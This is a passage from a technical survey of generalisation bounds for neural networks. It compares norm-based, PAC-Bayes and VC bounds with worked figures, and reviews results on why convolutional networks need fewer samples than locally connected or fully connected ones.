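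*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) also studies the Frobenius distance from fixed starting weights. For one hidden layer, it gives a bound that depends on this distance and on the spectral norm of the starting matrix, but not on width. This bound too requires a smooth activation function, so it does not cover ReLUs, whose slope jumps at zero.

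Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, removed that requirement for networks with one hidden layer. Their measure is a path-norm. For each hidden unit, multiply the distance its incoming weights have moved by the absolute value of its outgoing weight, then add up the results:

κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖.

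This is never larger than the product of the Frobenius distance and the length of the output weights. If the output weights are equal and only one of k units has moved, it is smaller by a factor of √k. The proof subtracts each unit's starting output and then groups the units by how far they have moved, with each group covering twice the distance of the one before. Handling all groups and units together multiplies the bound by only a logarithmic factor in the width. A lower bound for networks with Frobenius caps matches the result up to that factor.

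Lei and Xie computed their bound, including all its constants, for ReLU networks on two easy tasks, telling ones from sevens in 13,007 MNIST images and aeroplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The widest network had 262,144 hidden units and more than 200 million parameters. Their bound was the only one they compared that stayed below 1 in every setting.

They call any value below 1 non-vacuous, but with two classes a bound has to be below 0.5 to beat guessing. Their formula also covers only the generalisation gap, so the training loss has to be added to it. They stopped training once the training error fell below 0.1 or after a fixed number of passes through the data, which helps keep the weights close to their initial values. The result is still notable for a uniform convergence bound on networks with thousands of times more parameters than examples.

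### Low rank and uneven noise

Trained weight matrices often have a few large singular values and many small ones, especially in deep networks. To exploit this, Ledent and colleagues choose a threshold and split each matrix into a part with the singular values above it and a part with the rest. The first part has low rank, so it takes few parameters to describe. The second has a small norm, so they use a norm-based cover for it. A parameter p between 0 and 2, which we may choose for each layer after training, sets the balance between counting parameters and measuring norms.

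At p = 0, the method counts the parameters of low-rank matrices. An L-layer network of width k whose matrices have rank r then needs on the order of k·r·L² examples instead of k²·L². If the weight matrix of network A's hidden layer had rank 10, it would count as (784 + 600) × 10 = 13,840 parameters instead of 470,400.

Low rank and closeness to the starting weights are hard to combine, because a random starting matrix has full rank and a matrix that has moved only slightly from it generally does too. Ledent and colleagues recommend measuring the weights' distance from zero for their bounds, whereas the older norm-based bounds usually improve when distance is measured from the starting weights. They describe those older bounds as mostly vacuous by a wide margin. They mention an exception, a PAC-Bayes bound that gives non-vacuous values for some two-layer networks with smooth activation functions,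 though it applies to randomised predictors.

PAC-Bayes arguments provide another route to spectral bounds. They add random noise to the trained weights, small enough that the outputs usually change by less than a quarter of the margin. The more noise the network tolerates, the smaller the bound. For noise of equal size in every direction, the resulting gap is of order

√(B²·L²·k·ln(Lk)·Φ/(γ²n)), where Φ = (s₁·…·s_L)²·Σᵢ Fᵢ²/sᵢ².

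Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky showed that this never improves on their own bound, up to logarithmic factors. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets the noise vary by direction, with less noise where the output is more sensitive. A "sensitivity matrix" describes how strongly each change in the weights can affect the output, and a formula then gives the best noise for that matrix. Different assumptions about the matrix produce a family of bounds, including versions for residual and convolutional networks.

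The improvement depends on structure in the network. If only a few directions matter, the factor k·ln(Lk) shrinks to the number of outputs. Otherwise, Yi and colleagues use a matrix that treats all directions within a layer alike, and the factor becomes k². For a fully connected network of A's width, the bound is then roughly nine times larger than the older one, if the hidden constants are equal.

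### Figures for network A

To compare the bounds numerically, we need network A's norms. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (Golikov, 2020) derives the usual initialization for ReLU networks, random weights with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, which determines the approximate norms before training. We did not measure the norms after training. We assume they follow the pattern that Daniely and Granot describe, in which norms keep their order of magnitude and the distance moved is much smaller. We scale every image to length 1 and leave out the biases.

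| Quantity | At the start | After training (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the hidden layer | 2.65 | 4 |
| Frobenius norm of the hidden layer | 34.6 | 35 |
| Frobenius distance moved by the hidden layer | 0 | 5 |
| Length of the output weights | 1.41 | 2 |
| Margin γ | – | 1 |

We also assume that all hidden units have weight vectors of the same length that have moved the same distance, and outgoing weights of the same size. The lengths then sum to 857 and the distances to 122. The table applies each bound with its published constants, δ = 0.05, and caps on the norms fixed in advance. Each figure leaves out the share of training images with a margin below 1, which has to be added.

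| Bound | Measure of size | Measure divided by √n | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral, measured from zero | 1,787 | 730% | 4.3 million % |
| Spectral, hidden layer measured from the start | 283 | 116% | 670,000% |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 70 | 29% | 154% |
| Path-norm, measured from zero | 70 | 29% | 116% |
| Path-norm, measured from the start | 10 | 4% | 111% |

All five bounds are vacuous. Constants and logarithms account for a factor of almost 6,000 in the spectral bound measured from zero, but it would be vacuous even without them. Sparsification is inefficient when many units have weights of similar size. Approximating the hidden layer with an average error of 1 per image would take about 857², or 735,000, random draws, which is more than the layer's 470,400 weights.

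The other three bounds come much closer to being useful. For the Frobenius bound to fall below 50%, nearly all training images would need a margin of about 3.2 with the same norms. The spectral norms do not rule this out, since they allow outputs of up to 8 on images of length 1. For the path-norm bound measured from the start to fall below 50%, the hidden layer would have to move about 2.2 instead of 5, still with margins of 1. The 111% is also somewhat pessimistic, because it is calculated for the least favourable arrangement of the images.

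Even when width doesn't appear in a bound's formula, it can increase the bound by increasing the norms. The random starting weights contribute 49 of the 70 in the Frobenius product. With 1,200 hidden units instead of 600, the hidden layer's starting norm rises from 34.6 to 49, and the Frobenius bound rises by about 40% if training moves the weights equally far. The path-norm measured from the starting weights remains 10, and its bound rises only slightly because it depends on the logarithm of the width.

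## Taking account of shared and local weights in convolutional networks

A convolution is a linear map, so we can write it as an ordinary weight matrix and apply any bound for fully connected networks to it. The result is valid, but it ignores the pattern in the matrix. Take a row of five pixels, with a zero beyond each end, and one filter with weights a, b and c. The layer's matrix is

```
b c 0 0 0
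a b c 0 0
0 a b c 0
0 0 a b c
0 0 0 a b
```

In a fully connected layer of this size, all 25 entries are free parameters. A locally connected layer, which keeps the zeros but gives every position its own weights, has 13 free parameters, and the convolution has three.

The differences are much larger in network B. Its second convolution layer turns 25,088 numbers (32 channels of 784 positions) into another 25,088, so its matrix has 629 million entries but only 9,216 different weights. The table compares B with two versions that have the same units, one without weight sharing and one without sharing or locality. All three networks average the last layer's channels before the output.

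| | Convolutional (B) | Locally connected | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 320 | 250,880 | 19.7 million |
| Second and third layers, each | 9,248 | 7.25 million | 629 million |
| Output | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Parameters, W | 18,849 | 14.8 million | 1.28 billion |

### How repeated entries inflate the norms

The Frobenius norm of the matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so it counts each filter weight once for every position where the filter is applied. Ignoring the edges, a filter used at 784 positions gives a matrix whose norm is √784 = 28 times the filter's own. In *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out that a bound with a product of Frobenius norms includes such a factor for every layer, and so grows exponentially with depth.

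For B, the three convolution layers contribute a factor of 28³. The output layer divides this by 28, because averaging spreads each output weight over 784 positions. This leaves a factor of 784. Since the number of examples needed grows with the square of the norms, this factor multiplies the number of examples by about 615,000.

With the usual random starting weights, each of B's filter layers has a norm of 8 and the output weights have length 1.41. If training leaves these norms unchanged, the images have length 1, the margin is 1 and the network has no biases, the Frobenius bound from the previous section allows a gap of about 1.6 million per cent.

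The spectral bound has a similar problem because it replaces one Frobenius norm with the sum of the lengths of the units' weight vectors, which a convolution repeats across positions. Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, show that for 3×3 filters on 784 positions this sum is at least 784/3 (about 261) times a comparable norm of the filters themselves.

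### The VC bound with shared filters

The VC proof allows shared weights, as noted earlier, so each of B's filter weights counts as one variable. The averaging before the output does not affect the argument, because it multiplies some terms of the polynomials by 1/784, which does not change the polynomials' degree.

The same formula as for network A now gives:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
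| W₁, W₂, W₃, W₄ | running totals of parameters | 320; 9,568; 18,816; 18,849 |
| S | sum of these | 47,553 |
| Effective depth | 47,553 / 18,849 | 2.52 |
| R | 25,088 × (1 + 2 + 3) + 4 × 1 | 150,532 |
| Outer logarithm | log₂(4e × 150,532 × 19.64) | 24.94 |
| VC bound | 4 + 47,553 × 24.94 | 1.19 million |

B has 125 times as many units as A, but its bound is about a thirteenth of A's 15.3 million. The number of units affects the bound only through R, which is inside the logarithm. Doubling the height and width of the images would quadruple the number of units but raise the bound by 9%. The locally connected and fully connected versions of B have the same R but far more variables, so their bounds are larger, at 929 million and 80 billion.

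Even the bound of 1.19 million is about 20 times the number of training images. If the hidden constant is 1, an error of 5% would require 24 million images in the realisable case and 474 million in the agnostic case. The bound is also loose. It amounts to 63 bits per parameter for B, so if a computer stores the parameters as 32-bit numbers, counting their possible settings gives a bound about half as large, 603,000 points. For real-valued weights, solving the product over layers numerically, without merging its factors, lowers the bound to about 890,000.

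### Counting parameters by their effect on the loss

The VC bound allows weights of any size. *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Long and Sedghi, 2019) keeps the dependence on the parameter count but restricts how far the filters can move from their starting values. In its basic setting, images have length at most 1, the output weights are fixed at length 1, and each starting convolution has a spectral norm of 1, so it never lengthens its input.

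Let βᵢ be the spectral norm of the change in layer i's full matrix, and let β be the sum of the βᵢ over the L convolution layers. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes at most λ times as fast as the network's output. For the ramp loss, λ is 1/γ. The proof has four steps.

1. Change one layer. The signal entering layer j has length at most the product of the earlier spectral norms, and the later layers magnify any change by at most the product of theirs. Each norm is at most 1 + βᵢ, and the product of all of them is at most (1 + β/L)^L, which is below e^β. The loss therefore changes by at most λe^β times the spectral norm of the change in layer j.

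2. Change the other layers too, one at a time. The effects add up, so the loss changes by at most λe^β times the total distance between the two sets of filters.

3. Cover the filters. The permitted filters lie in a ball of radius β in a space of W dimensions. By comparing volumes, (3β/r)^W balls of radius r are enough to cover it. With r = ε/(λe^β), a list of (3βλe^β/ε)^W networks comes within ε of the loss of every network in the class.

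4. Take the logarithm. It is W·(β + ln(3βλ/ε)), so the exponential e^β has shrunk to a single β.

For β of at least 5, the resulting bound is

generalisation gap ≤ C·√((W·(β + ln λ) + ln(1/δ))/n),

where C is an unspecified constant. Dudley's integral, applied in the standard way, would have lost the advantage of step 4, so Long and Sedghi use a sharper result by Evarist Giné and Armelle Guillou. For small β they have another version, in which W contributes βλ√(W/n). A third suits networks with a low training loss: its excess term shrinks like 1/n, at the price of multiplying the training loss by slightly more than 1.

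The size of the image does not appear in the bound because W counts each filter weight once, and because the spectral norm of a change in a filter layer is at most the sum of the absolute changes in its weights, however many positions use them.

For B, with 18,720 filter weights, λ = 1 and β = 5, the bound on the gap is 125 percentage points even if C is 1. The small-β version gives a bound of about 56β percentage points, which is below 50 only if the filters have moved less than 0.9 in total. Random starting filters also usually have spectral norms above 1. A more general theorem in the paper covers norms up to 1 + ν, but it adds νL to β.

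Long and Sedghi compare their bound with the spectral bound in a case that they can calculate exactly. Every layer starts as the identity, with c channels, q×q filters and p×p images, and training adds 1/q² to every filter weight. The main terms are then proportional to

- c^(3/2)·q·L/√n for their bound, and
- (c + 1)^L·√c·(p²/q)·L^(3/2)·λ·log(pcL)/√n for the spectral bound.

With three layers of B's dimensions, and leaving out the logarithm and √n, the new bound is about 1,600 and the spectral bound about 276 million. This example favours the new bound because all the weights move in the same direction, which raises each layer's spectral norm from 1 to 33, and the spectral bound multiplies those norms. If the same kind of change is small enough that β = 1, the new bound is about 166 and the spectral bound about 4,550. Only the spectral bound grows with image size.

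Their experiments used a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of channels, the learning rate and the batch size, and averaged each setting over five random starts. The gap between test and training error rose with the product of W and the distance moved. But the gap stayed almost flat as they added channels, and they suggest this fits the bound because wider networks eventually move less. For that to explain a flat gap, the distance would have to fall in inverse proportion to W, and the separate term W·ln λ would still grow unless the margin stayed near 1. The plots show only how the gap changes with one factor in the bound, and do not give a guaranteed error.

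### Letting each filter's norm count once

A bound can also use norms without the parameter count, as in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues, 2019), which first appeared on the same day as Long and Sedghi's paper.

A convolution applies one small linear map to every patch of an image. We can therefore treat the patches as the data points, so 60,000 images give 47 million data points for one of B's layers. A classical covering bound by Tong Zhang controls the largest error over all data points and depends only logarithmically on their number. Applying a filter 784 times per image instead of once therefore increases the bound only slightly at this step.

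For one convolution layer followed by a fully connected layer, the resulting gap is of order R/√n, up to logarithms, where

R^(2/3) = [b₀·a₁·max(1/b₁, √w·a*/γ)]^(2/3) + [b₁·a₂/γ]^(2/3).

Here a₁ is the sum of the distances the individual filters have moved, and a₂ is the Frobenius distance the output weights have moved. The longest patch in any image has length b₀, the hidden layer's signal has length at most b₁, and the longest output weight vector has length a*. Pooling leaves w positions.

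The bound can again depend on image size through √w, as Graf and colleagues note, but a patch is also much shorter than the whole image. In an evenly bright 28×28 image of length 1, a 3×3 patch has length of about 0.11. Without pooling, √w·b₀ is then 28 × 0.11, or about 3. Pooling each 2×2 block into one position halves this product.

In deeper networks, Ledent and colleagues' 2019 bound still includes a product of the spectral norms of the full convolution matrices, or of measured substitutes for them. Long and Sedghi's bound avoids this product. But the 2019 bound has no factor of √W, so it suits networks with many weights that have changed little from their starting values. Ledent and colleagues stress that it shrinks towards zero as the weights approach those values, unlike bounds that count parameters. Long and Sedghi's small-β version also shrinks towards zero, but it keeps the factor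 √W.

### Using locality without sharing

Neither of these approaches works if every position has its own filter. Galanti and colleagues' bound still works, because it relies only on each unit taking input from a few positions. They adapt the argument that peels off one layer at a time, so that each step passes from a unit to the positions in its patch instead of to the whole layer below. The step then replaces the combined contribution of those positions with the largest contribution from any one of them, times the square root of the patch size.

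Let tᵢ be the number of positions that a unit in layer i reads, and T the largest of these. Let z be the root-mean-square length of the strongest input pixel over the training images. The size of the network, ρ, is a product over layers of the largest norm of the weights used at any one position. Then

Rademacher complexity ≤ (ρ·z/√n)·(1 + √(2L·ln(2T)))·√(t₁·…·t_L).

The result is the same whether positions share a filter or use different filters of the same norm. For B, with the starting norms above and pixels of equal average brightness, it gives a gap of about 4,900%, less than 1/300 of the figure from the full matrices. Digits have most of their ink in the centre, so the actual figure would be higher.

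Galanti and colleagues describe their bounds as "almost non-vacuous" on simple problems. The main experiment trained networks to tell two classes apart in CIFAR-5m, a set of six million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They fixed the norms of all layers but the last and applied weight decay to that one. For the five-layer network, they found:

| Training images | ρ | ρ/√n | Test error minus training error |
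|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82 | 2.60 | 7.4 points |
| 10,000 | 68 | 0.68 | 1.3 points |
| 100,000 | 65 | 0.21 | 0.1 points |

The norm ρ stopped growing as the amount of data increased, so ρ/√n kept falling. In further experiments on MNIST, this ratio generally fell with depth and stayed about the same with more channels. A bound that depends on W would have risen in both cases.

But ρ/√n is only one factor of the bound. The five-layer network has four layers of 3×3 filters, and its last layer takes input from 25 positions, so the patch sizes contribute a factor of √(9⁴ × 25) = 405 and the depth term a factor of 7. With pixels of length about 1, the whole expression is around 450 at the largest sample size, 182,394 images, where ρ/√n is 0.15. The theorem also assumes that the network reproduces every training label exactly, whereas these networks had training errors of around 3%. The experiments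 therefore support the idea that ρ stays under control with this kind of training, but they do not show that the bound is close to giving a useful guarantee.

In their 2025 paper on low-rank networks, Ledent and colleagues also object to the factor from the patch sizes, which makes the bound grow exponentially with depth unless each patch covers a single position. With 3×3 filters, the factor triples at every layer and reaches 59,049 after ten layers, and the number of examples needed grows with the square of the factor.

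The objection does not apply to some networks whose patches do not overlap. Suppose an image has 2^L pixels and each layer joins neighbouring positions in non-overlapping pairs until one position is left. The patch sizes multiply to 2^L, but if the pixels are about equally bright, each contributes only about 2^(−L) of the image's squared length. These two factors cancel, so the bound grows with depth only as √L if ρ stays fixed. Patches in ordinary networks overlap. The patch sizes of the three filter layers in B multiply to 729, although each final unit depends on only 49 pixels.

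Galanti and colleagues take their result as a sign that locality, more than weight sharing, explains why convolutional networks do well. An upper bound cannot settle this, because a proof that doesn't use sharing cannot show that sharing has no value. Pitas, Loukas and colleagues (2019), in *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds*, found a similar coincidence and concluded nearly the opposite.

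Pitas and colleagues adapted the PAC-Bayes version of the spectral bound, which adds random noise to each layer's matrix. For q×q filters with a input channels and b output channels, the spectral norm of this noise is about q(√a + √b) times the noise level, whether or not the positions share their noise. Networks with shared weights and networks with only local weights therefore get the same formula, up to logarithms, though its value can differ because it also contains the norms of the trained weights. They conclude that spectral bounds take account of the zeros in a convolution's matrix but not the benefit of treating shifted images alike.

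As further evidence, they trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, then replaced half of the images with either shifted or slightly warped copies of the other half and trained it again. They changed the test images in the same way. At equal spectral complexity, the gap was smaller with warped copies than with ordinary images, and smallest with shifted copies. The bound has no term for this difference. Because they trained only one architecture, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from weight sharing and how much from less varied data.

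### How much capacity does a trained network need?

The bounds so far measure the capacity of the network that training happens to produce. Graf and colleagues ask how much we could shrink the hypothesis class before training without making the test error worse. They call this possible reduction excess capacity.

To measure it, they derive two bounds from the sparsification argument behind the spectral bound. For a convolution layer with W weights, there are at most 2W simple convolutions to draw from. Counting ordered sequences of K draws gives at most (2W)^K results, whose logarithm is K·ln(2W), and this again leads to a norm-based bound. Counting only how often each convolution is drawn gives at most (K + 1)^(2W) results, whose logarithm is 2W·ln(K + 1). Since K grows with the square of the weight norm, this second count leads to a parameter-based bound in which the norms appear only inside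 a logarithm. Both bounds also cover residual networks, in which connections skip over layers.

They then trained ResNet18, without its usual normalisation layers, on three image collections. Every 15 updates, they adjusted the filters to bring each layer's spectral norm and its distance from the starting weights back within set caps. The table compares unconstrained training with the tightest caps that did not raise the test error. The capacities are bounds on Rademacher complexity.

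| | Test error | Norm-based capacity | Parameter-based capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24% → 21% | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ → 1.8 × 10⁸ | 880 → 780 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% → 52% | 1.7 × 10¹¹ → 2.6 × 10⁸ | 930 → 790 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62% → 62% | 4.5 × 10¹³ → 8.9 × 10⁸ | 1,100 → 890 |

The norm-based capacity is 4,500 times larger for the hardest task than for the easiest without caps, but only about five times larger with them. Training on the harder tasks thus produced large norms that the networks did not need for their test accuracy. The capped networks also had smaller generalization gaps, 15 to 21 points instead of 24 to 62, largely because they no longer fitted all the training labels.

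All these capacities are useless as guarantees because they exceed 1, the largest possible Rademacher complexity for a loss between 0 and 1. The parameter-based figures are much closer to 1, but they hardly change with the caps. Graf and colleagues therefore prefer the norm-based measure for explaining behaviour, even though it gives the looser bound. They also chose the caps by looking at the test error, which is a reasonable way to find out what is possible but means that the same test images cannot be used to certify the result.

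### Low-rank filters

The caps shrink the weights without reducing their number. The low-rank bound of 2025, which has a convolutional version, reduces the effective number. A layer's filters can be written as a matrix with one row per filter, which is 32×288 for each of B's later layers. In its parameter-counting form, the bound replaces the 9,216 weights of such a layer with (32 + 288) × rank, or 2,560 at rank 8. Above rank 28 this exceeds the ordinary count, so the bound improves only if the matrix's rank is at least four below its maximum of 32.

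Ledent and colleagues evaluated their 2025 bound on CIFAR-10 networks with three convolution layers and five fully connected layers, keeping every spectral norm at or below 1. They compared it with other bounds using only the main terms, without constants or logarithms. Their bound was the smallest and grew most slowly as the networks became wider. When they tuned the balance between norms and parameter counts for each layer, the result was often pure parameter counting for the convolution layers and more reliance on norms for the fully connected layers. They consider this unsurprising, because filters already have few parameters and repeating them over many patches raises the spectral norm. The experiment varied the width of only the fully connected layers, so it gives little evidence about how the bound would change with more channels.

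## Comparing how many samples convolutional and fully connected networks need

The VC bound for network B is about a thirteenth of the bound for network A, but both are only upper bounds, so they do not prove that B needs fewer images. Showing that fully connected networks need more samples requires a task that a convolutional network provably learns from n examples and a fully connected network provably does not.

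Du, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional or Recurrent Neural Network?*, proved bounds that look like such a comparison. They study a filter of m weights that moves along an input of N numbers. The model adds up the filter's outputs without an activation function, and the labels are real numbers that come from a model of this kind plus noise. Least squares then needs about m/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a root-mean-square prediction error of ε, and no method can improve on that order. A linear model with a separate weight for every input needs about N/ε² examples, which is about 87 times as many when m = 9 and N = 784.

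However, *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) points out that these two rates apply to different tasks. The rate N/ε² is for learning every linear function of N inputs, most of which no filter can produce. When the labels come from a filter, a method could search only the settings of the N weights that correspond to a filter, and m/ε² examples would again be enough.

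The same objection applies to nonlinear networks. A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional one can, so some training method can set the surplus weights to zero, copy the others across positions and do equally well. A lower bound for fully connected networks on such a task must therefore restrict the training method.

### The rotation argument

Li and colleagues restrict it to methods that behave identically on rotated data. Rotating the data here means multiplying every input by the same orthogonal matrix R. This preserves lengths and angles but mixes the values of different pixels, so a rotated digit usually looks like noise. Gradient descent on a fully connected network is one of these methods.

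1. A first-layer unit depends on its input x only through the product w·x. If we replace x with Rx and w with Rw, the product stays the same, and so does everything that later layers compute from it.
2. The gradient for w is a weighted sum of the training inputs. On rotated data it is R times the original gradient, so after one step the new weights are still R times the old ones.
3. This continues at every step. The second network therefore always gives Rx the same output as the first gives x.
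4. If the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with the same variance, Rw is exactly as likely as w. Training on rotated data therefore has the same chance of success as training on the original data.

A method of this kind has to learn all rotated versions of a task at once, regardless of the network's width or depth. The argument fails for a convolutional network because a rotation can mix pixels from different patches, and no change to the filter can undo the mixing.

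For example, suppose each input has one nonzero pixel, equal to +1 or −1, and the label is that value. A fully connected network's prediction on a new input can depend only on the input's inner products with the training inputs. If the new input's nonzero pixel was zero in every training input, all these inner products are zero, so the prediction cannot reflect the sign. With 784 pixels and 391 training examples, this happens for more than half of new inputs, and the error is at least 25%. A convolutional network that applies a one-pixel filter across the input and sums the outputs can learn the task from one example.

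In the main theorem, each example has N independent Gaussian inputs, and its label depends on whether the first half, a, has a larger sum of squares than the second half, b. A rotation can replace a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which turns the difference between the sums of squares into 2a·b. Also rotating b by any orthogonal matrix V gives 2a·Vb. The fully connected network therefore has to be able to learn the sign of a·Vb for every V. For 784 inputs, V is a 392×392 matrix with 76,636 degrees of freedom. Each label provides at most one bit of information, so for some target error that does not depend on N, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the degrees of freedom, which is order N².

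A two-layer convolutional network that squares its inputs and pools each half separately has only a few weights to learn and needs about (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, regardless of N. Such a separation always depends on how well the architecture suits the task. Network B would not have this advantage, because it averages over the whole image and so barely distinguishes one half from the other.

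Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so a single task is hard for every method that the argument covers. The VC dimension of the rotated functions only implies that each method has some hard distribution, which may differ between methods. Li and colleagues also tested a similar task on colour images, where the label indicates which of two colour channels has the larger norm. Convolutional networks did consistently better than fully connected ones on both Gaussian noise and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the theorem does not cover the photographs.

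The N² bound does not apply to some common training methods. Adam and AdaGrad, for example, scale each weight's step by its own past gradients, so the result depends on which directions in the input space correspond to individual pixels. The result still does not change if we reorder the pixels in the same way in every image.

| | Unaffected by any rotation | Unaffected by reordering pixels |
|---|---|---|
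| Optimiser | SGD, with or without momentum | also Adam, AdaGrad |
| First-layer starting weights | independent Gaussian | also other independent draws from one distribution |
| Penalty on weights | squared length | also sum of absolute values |
| Lower bound | order N² | order N, on a different task |

The N² bound applies only when all the choices come from the middle column, so it doesn't cover any method that uses Adam. For the methods in the last column, Li and colleagues use black images with two white pixels, which are either next to each other or one pixel apart. A method that treats all pixel orderings alike can learn which pixels are neighbours only from the examples. It needs at least N/10 examples to reach an average error of 25%, or about 78 for a row of 784 pixels. A two-layer convolutional network makes no errors after seven examples, with probability 95%.

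### Separating locality from weight sharing

These results do not show whether the advantage comes from small patches or from shared filters. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, separate the two by adding a locally connected network to the comparison. In their task, the N Gaussian inputs form neighbouring pairs. For each half of the input, we add up the differences between the squares within each pair, and the target is proportional to the product of the two sums. With a fixed target error, and ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, the numbers of examples are:

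- convolutional: order log²N is enough
- locally connected: order N is enough and necessary
- fully connected: at least order N²

The lower bounds again come from changes to the data that do not affect training. In a locally connected network, each pair of inputs has its own two weights, which start with the same distribution, so swapping the two inputs of any pair does not affect training. There are 2^(N/2) combinations of swaps, and telling them apart takes order N examples with either SGD or Adam. A convolutional network uses the same filter for every pair, so swapping one pair but not the next does affect training, and the argument does not apply. For fully connected networks, Wang and Wu use all rotations, as Li and colleagues do, and their proof again requires SGD and Gaussian starting weights.

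The upper bounds are for networks that exactly minimise the training loss plus a penalty on the weights, and Wang and Wu do not show that SGD finds these networks. Part of the difference in how many samples the two architectures need could therefore come from the training method.

The same paper shows that a convolutional network can learn a function that depends on only a few of its N inputs, even if they are far apart. About log²N examples are enough if the function is suitably smooth and each layer halves the length of the signal. After log₂N layers, a unit can then combine inputs from opposite ends of the image. In an experiment with 4,096 inputs and 400 examples, convolutional networks learned such functions, while a fully connected network and linear regression overfitted. Network B cannot combine distant pixels because it is limited to 7×7 patches.

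### A signal in one of several patches

Both of these Gaussian tasks are difficult because of how two halves of the input interact. Images more often contain a local object that can appear in different places, so *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task with a movable signal. Each image has P patches of D numbers each. To generate an example, we choose a patch and a label of ±1 at random, place the label times a fixed but unknown unit vector in that patch, and add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the whole image.

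Each network has one hidden layer of P units. In the locally connected and convolutional versions, each unit reads one patch. The table below gives the rates for a small constant error, up to constants and logarithms. The last column uses σ = 1, with P = 16 and D = 49 for a 28×28 image divided into 7×7 patches.

| Network | At least | Enough | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | σ²P²D | – | at least 12,544 |
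| Locally connected | σ²PD | σ²P(P + D) | 784 to 1,040 |
| Convolutional | – | σ²(P + D) | 65 is enough |

The factor D comes from estimating a signal with D entries. A locally connected network has to estimate the signal separately in every patch, and only one example in P has the signal in a given patch, which multiplies the total by P. A fully connected network must also learn where the patches are. After an unknown rotation, the signal for each patch can point in almost any direction in the full PD-dimensional space, so each of the P estimates takes about σ²PD examples instead of σ²D. A convolutional network avoids both extra factors because its patches are built in and every example helps train the same filter.

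The upper bounds contain P + D rather than the expected D. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra P to their analysis of gradient descent, though they suggest that efficient algorithms may actually need the extra samples. The extra P limits the advantage they can guarantee at each stage to PD/(P + D), which is always less than both P and D. With patches of a single pixel, the guaranteed advantage disappears.

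Unlike Wang and Wu, they prove their upper bounds for a form of gradient descent from the same family as the methods in the lower bounds, which makes the comparison fairer. It takes only two steps, the first of which aligns each filter slightly with the signal. In the second step, the activation function, which sets small values to zero, removes most patches that contain only noise, so the filter aligns much more closely. The task still favours the convolutional network, because its patches exactly match those in the data.

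### How sharing changes the course of training

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculate the whole course of training instead of bounding the number of examples. Their inputs have P positions with D Gaussian features each. A one-filter convolutional teacher network gives each input a real-valued label, and a convolutional or locally connected student network learns these labels by SGD, using each example once. In the limit of large D with P fixed, a small system of differential equations describes the error exactly, and simulations with D = 1,000 already match its predictions. This setting resembles the later layers of a convolutional network, which often have many channels and few positions.

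If the positions are uncorrelated, the locally connected student needs exactly P times as many examples as the convolutional student to reach any given error. Each example contributes P terms to the gradient of a shared filter, but only one to the gradient of each separate filter. The result holds at any learning rate if both students use the same one.

The size of the filter has a smaller effect. By solving the equations numerically, Mori and Weber found that a convolutional student needs order D examples if its filter covers as many positions as the teacher's, and order D log D if it covers more. A larger filter has room for the teacher's pattern in several places, and training first reaches a plateau where the filter matches placements on the left and right equally well. Training leaves the plateau only when a random imbalance in the starting weights has grown large enough. The imbalance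 starts at about 1/√D and grows exponentially, so this takes a time proportional to log D.

Neighbouring parts of real images are strongly correlated, and this correlation can reverse the advantage of sharing filters. A shared filter produces similar errors at correlated positions, and these add up in the output, whereas the errors of separate filters partly cancel. The convolutional student therefore has a larger error than the locally connected student when labels are noisy and both use the same small learning rate. By Mori and Weber's formulas, its error is 2.3 times as large for four positions, a correlation of 0.5 and a teacher of unit size.

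This reversal is partly due to the choice of learning rate. When Mori and Weber chose the best constant rate for each student and each length of training, the locally connected student did better than the convolutional one in short runs but worse in long runs. The switch came later when the correlation was stronger. They assumed the same correlation between every pair of positions, whereas in natural images it weakens with distance.

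Training on shifted copies of each example can replace weight sharing, at least in the setting that Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*. Each input consists of N Gaussian numbers, and the teacher applies P shifted versions of a single filter of length N, where P grows more slowly than √N. The paper compares SGD training with one filter shared across all shifts, with independent filters, and with independent filters plus all P shifted copies of every example.

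The result depends on the activation function's information exponent, p. This is the lowest degree, not counting the constant term, that appears when we write the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family for Gaussian inputs. A higher exponent means a weaker signal at the start of training. For polynomial activation functions with p of at least 3, the numbers of new examples are, up to logarithms:

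- shared filter: N^(p−1)
- independent filters with shifted copies: N^(p−1)
- independent filters alone: P·N^(p−1)

Waber and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds for the step sizes they use. A purely quadratic activation function gives the same ratio, N to PN. The shifted copies make the gradient less noisy, so training can take larger steps. They leave the average gradient unchanged because the teacher and the input distribution are already the same under every shift. The copies do not count toward n, and they reduce the n that training needs, but they require more computation per example.

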